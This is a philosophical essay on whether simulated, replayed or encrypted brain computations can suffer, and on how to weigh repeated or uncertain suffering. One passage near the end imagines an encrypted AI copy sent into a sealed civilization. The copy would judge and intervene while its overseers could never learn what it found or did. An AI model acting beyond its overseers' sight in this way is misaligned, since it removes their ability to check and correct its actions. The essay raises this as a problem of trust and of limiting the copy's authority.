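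Critics of computational theories often imagine a computer made of toilet paper, or of windmills and old beer cans, and appeal to the intuition that such things can't have minds. Maudlin, who also opposes these theories, calls this "the ploy of funny instantiation" and rejects it because he can't think of any reason to give the intuition weight. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but he finds it just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons do.

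Once the pad is gone, the bytes fit every possible history, which supports premise 5 better than the harmless description does. That reason doesn't apply to the sum with the rocks or to the encrypted simulation, so anyone who calls those harmless because they look like arithmetic is relying only on the description.

After a couple of days of discussion, asr's only firm conclusion was that moral intuition "doesn't work in these cases". Another commenter thought that our intuitions do work but conflict, so we must think carefully about the tradeoffs. asr's conclusion casts doubt on more than premise 5, because if we discard the judgment that writing random bytes is harmless on the grounds that the case is strange, we may also have to discard the judgment that simulating Smith's torture is wrong. The screams make the simulation seem wrong, but the plain replay would produce the same screams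 through the same speakers.

If ordinary torture is wrong and the material doesn't matter, we can also infer that the simulation is wrong. But Chalmers's argument that the material doesn't matter relies on the judgment that it is implausible for a rational person not to notice their experience fading, and nobody has met such a person either. A thorough sceptic would therefore still judge ordinary torture wrong but have no opinion about the rest of the sequence. That avoids the contradiction but doesn't help us decide whether to run the simulation.

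One commenter rejected even the verdict on the torture, arguing that torturing Smith and then restoring him has the same consequences as forging your own memory of having done it, since either way Smith is fine afterwards and you remember torturing him. But this counts only what remains after the torture. As another commenter pointed out, if things are bad only because of what they lead to, the explanation never ends, so something has to be bad in itself. Pain is an obvious candidate. asr gave the example of abusing a dying person, which is wrong even though the victim will soon be dead.

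### Causing pain and keeping a record of it

A commenter under asr's post suggested asking how much Smith would pay to prevent each scenario. His answer might depend on who knows about the scenario. In one variation, Smith knows nothing of what happened in the simulation, but he finds out that anyone can download a file called John_Smith_Pain.Sim and that a million people have done so within a day. He might pay a lot to prevent this even if he were certain that playing the file hurts nobody. Similarly, publishing photographs of real torture can wrong the victim even though photographs can't feel pain.

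Encryption affects these wrongs differently. Once the key is gone, nobody can watch the recording, so it no longer humiliates Smith. But if an encrypted simulation is running and contains someone in pain, losing the key doesn't relieve that person's pain, and it prevents anyone from checking on them.

Storing the recording also creates a risk. Every timestep is a complete brain state, so anyone with the simulation program could load timestep 400 and start a new run from there. Even someone who thinks neither storage nor playback causes suffering therefore has a reason to destroy the recording or its key.

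The victim of a simulation might not be the man whose brain was scanned. The original Smith could be asleep at home while the simulation runs, and any pain would then be the simulated man's. One commenter imagined using a model of a generic person, with no name, no particular loved ones and no clear memories, to look up how somebody else would react. The commenter thought the generic person's sadness would be real and matter, but doubted that the other person would feel it. A torturer who predicted Smith's screams this way might be hurting someone other than Smith.

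### Whether a second run adds suffering

asr's simulation repeats the same ten seconds, so at normal speed it completes 360 runs an hour. Under duplication, that makes 360 experiences of agony. Under unification, it makes one. Even under duplication, nobody endures an hour of agony, because each run starts with the same memories and Smith never comes to dread the next. We could agree that there are 360 experiences and still disagree about whether together they are as bad as an hour of continuous torture.

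Speed raises a similar question. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether we should measure an experience's duration objectively or by how long it seems to the subject. If only objective duration matters, doubling the computer's speed halves the badness of each run, although Smith notices no difference.

Bostrom argued for duplication partly because he found unification's moral implications implausible. Under unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to making the copy. Torturing someone would also be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state happened to exist elsewhere.

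His other argument is that unification would undermine evidence from observation. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 kelvin, but far more will get the right answer. Our own measurement of 2.7 is evidence because we are more likely to be in the larger group. Under unification, though, each possible experience occurs exactly once, no matter how many brains have it. Mistaken observations would then be as common as correct ones, and our measurement would not be evidence of the true temperature.

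A defender of unification could count brains when weighing evidence but deny that extra brains add pain. They would then have to explain why we should expect a state more strongly when more brains are in it, but not consider it any worse.

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, argued that a single person can have two bodies. In his thought experiment, you and your duplicate are unconscious while a surgeon exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have switched. Zuboff concluded that you were in both places all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replied that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains moved or that they exchanged their matter. He also noted that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. If so, even someone who accepts Zuboff's view of persons can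 say that torturing both bodies causes twice the pain.

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* uses a choice to distinguish two reasons for giving repeated experiences less weight. Suppose you live in one of a hundred identical simulations. Under the first option, exactly one simulation is certain to survive. Under the second, there is a 1% chance that all hundred survive and a 99% chance that none do. Under both, your simulation has a 1% chance of surviving, and one simulation survives on average. Many people prefer the first option. They might believe in unification, the view that identical simulations produce only one experience. Or they might think that there are a hundred experiences, but that together they are not a hundred times as valuable as one.

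The second reason is less convincing for pain. We might value variety, or want to ensure that somebody carries on, but a tortured man gains nothing from his copy's suffering. If all hundred simulations contained only Smith's agony, the two options would be equally bad on average under duplication. Under unification, the option with a certain survivor would be a hundred times worse, because it guarantees agony that would otherwise have only a 1% chance.

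A commenter under asr's post suggested that repeated runs might count for more than their number. In quantum mechanics, probability is the square of amplitude, so doubling an amplitude makes an outcome four times as likely. If repeated runs worked this way, ten one-second runs would count as 10² = 100 seconds, ten times as much as a single ten-second run. But separate runs on an ordinary computer don't combine their amplitudes, so there is no physical reason to square their number.

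### Moral status without consciousness

If only feelings matter, the dispute about Smith is about which processes feel pain. But something might also have moral status because it has desires that can be frustrated, or because it is an agent with aims of its own. The Global Priorities Institute says that we have only a limited understanding of what, apart from felt unpleasantness, makes lives go badly.

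One commenter began to care less at the simulation step, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine can give you any experiences you like, but many people say they wouldn't plug in because they want to do things, not just seem to. This suggests that experience isn't all that makes a life good, but it gives us little reason to care less about simulated pain. An imaginary achievement may be worth less than a real one, but a headache in a dream can be just as unpleasant as one you have awake.

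People in pain don't always want to stop what is causing it. Someone eating a very hot curry, for example, may want to carry on. If torture is bad because the victim desperately wants it to stop, we should ask which versions of Smith want anything.

On many accounts, wanting something involves being disposed to act in ways that would get it. The simulated Smith has such dispositions whether or not he feels anything, so a critic who thinks computers can't be conscious hasn't yet shown that the simulation is harmless. The encrypted simulation has these dispositions too, although outsiders can't interpret what it does. The plain replay lacks them, because nothing about the recording would change if the torturer offered to stop. These accounts can therefore accept the change of material but reject the step to the replay.

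It also makes Maudlin's argument about idle machinery less troubling. A toothache may depend only on what is happening at the time, but a sleeping woman can still want her daughter to pass an exam, and that desire depends partly on what she would do if she woke up. It is less surprising that unused parts could affect what a system wants than that they could affect whether it feels pain.

It is hard to decide which dispositions count. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, and a chess program protects its queen, but few people think that frustrating either one wrongs it. Block's lookup table would also act exactly as Smith would, so an account based only on behaviour would imply that the table has his desires. We could require an agent to form plans and weigh reasons, which would exclude the thermostat. But if we require those plans to come from the right internal processes, we must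 again ask which changes to a mind's workings preserve the mind, and if we require consciousness, we face the original puzzle again.

### Acting on a small chance

Someone deciding whether to run the simulation may have to choose before anyone settles these questions. If there is a 1% chance that each run contains Smith's suffering, the expected number of tortures in 10,000 runs is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.

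Since the runs are identical, probably either all of them contain suffering or none does. The expected total of 100 tortures therefore reflects a 1% chance of 10,000 and a 99% chance of none. If unification is true, all the runs share one experience, and the expected total falls to 0.01. But someone who gives unification and duplication equal probability should still expect about 50 tortures, so doubts about whether repeated runs add suffering don't make the risk negligible.

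asr's machine that calculates or loads each state at random raises a related worry. No outsider can tell which it did, so a moral difference between the two would depend on something with no visible consequences, which asr thought was a problem for consequentialism. A commenter replied that starting the machine would be like playing Russian roulette. If calculating the states causes suffering, that suffering is a consequence even if nobody can detect it.

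If we multiply small probabilities of suffering by the number of calculations, we may have to conclude that all arithmetic is morally wrong. Suppose every ordinary calculation has one chance in a trillion of containing a moment of agony. The world's computers perform far more than a trillion calculations a second, so the expected number of agonizing moments is enormous. Yet shutting down every payroll department and hospital for this reason would be absurd.

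One reply is that a calculation with no known connection to a mind is as likely to contain bliss as agony, so the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't help when somebody has scanned Smith and tortured the simulated copy. It also won't satisfy people who think preventing agony matters more than creating bliss.

If almost any physical process contains every mind we can read into it, then the atoms of an idle computer also contain agony, and stopping the payroll program would not prevent any suffering. The possibility of hidden suffering should affect our decision only if the suffering depends on what we choose.

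Ordinary arithmetic might still add suffering. To take this possibility seriously for a particular calculation, we need some reason to connect it with a mind, such as that it was made from a brain scan or can predict what someone would do. The disguised simulation of Smith gives us both reasons. We shouldn't exempt a calculation just because it looks like simple arithmetic, since the torturer may have disguised it to get that exemption. Where the evidence is weaker, we can weigh the risk of suffering against the calculation's benefits, which are large for a hospital.

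A stricter policy would be to create an advanced digital mind only if we could turn an ordinary human brain into that mind through small replacements that preserve the brain's functional organization. We would then monitor the mind and keep it out of any state that works like suffering in humans. The policy allows simulating Smith reading a book but not Smith under torture. It also forbids the encrypted simulation whose key is lost, because nobody could monitor it.

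This policy doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness, but it relies on Chalmers's argument about switching between circuits. It is also very restrictive, since it excludes minds organized differently from ours even if they would be happy. And because it is about creating minds, it gives little guidance about what to do with one that already exists.

### A sealed civilization

Suppose explorers find a planet covered in computers running a civilization under homomorphic encryption, and nobody outside has the key. If jessicata is right that encryption doesn't remove consciousness, there may be billions of people inside. Their lives could be wonderful or horrific. The explorers can leave the computers alone, alter what they are running or switch them off.

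The case for switching them off is that encrypted computation is wasteful. If it takes a million times as much work as ordinary computation, the same machines could support a million times as many people, whose welfare the explorers could check. But the people inside already exist and may want to go on living. Ending their civilization might kill them all, unlike choosing not to run a simulation of Smith, which deprives no existing person of a life.

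The explorers might also treat the secrecy as evidence. Imagine five civilizations whose welfare is 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10, for an average of 0. If the best one can prove how well its people live, it has a reason to do so, and the average of the other four falls to −2.5. The next best then has a reason to prove its welfare too, which lowers the average of the remaining three to −5. Eventually, only the worst has a reason to stay hidden.

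This reasoning assumes that every civilization can provide proof, expects visitors and knows what proof they would accept. It also assumes that the people inside chose to be sealed, but they might have lost the key, or a tyrant might have locked them in. If so, we can infer little from their secrecy about whether they want to live, and any suffering is a reason to help them.

They may also have sealed themselves for protection. *Secure homes for digital people* describes a protected environment around a digital person that negotiates with the outside world for computing resources and decides what to do, such as pausing, if there aren't enough. Hiding the program as well as the data could slow the computation by a factor of about ten billion. The post suggests encrypting most of the computation homomorphically and using a more heavily protected controller to check and decrypt the results.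 If Smith's scan had been locked in such a home, his torturer couldn't have used it to run the simulation.

The explorers could in principle alter the civilization, because whoever runs a homomorphic computation usually knows which operations it performs and can encrypt new data for it. They could encrypt a copy of a trusted AI and rewrite the computation to give the copy the civilization's whole state as data. The copy could study that state, work out whether people are suffering, and intervene. It would see everything unencrypted from its own point of view, but the explorers would never learn what it found or did. They would have to trust its judgment completely, including its ability to understand an unfamiliar world with no guide to how it works.

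They would also have to decide how much authority to give the copy. A civilization might want outsiders to leave it alone, but that wish matters less if some of its members are torturing others. A cautious instruction would allow the copy to free people held against their will but not to change the civilization in any other way.

If the explorers can't alter it, they have to decide without knowing what is inside whether to preserve it or end it. Suppose they estimate that most civilizations contain more suffering than happiness, and end this one on that basis. Outsiders who knew as little about us could use the same estimate to justify ending our civilization. Most of us would want them to have much stronger evidence for ending it than for declining to create a new world.
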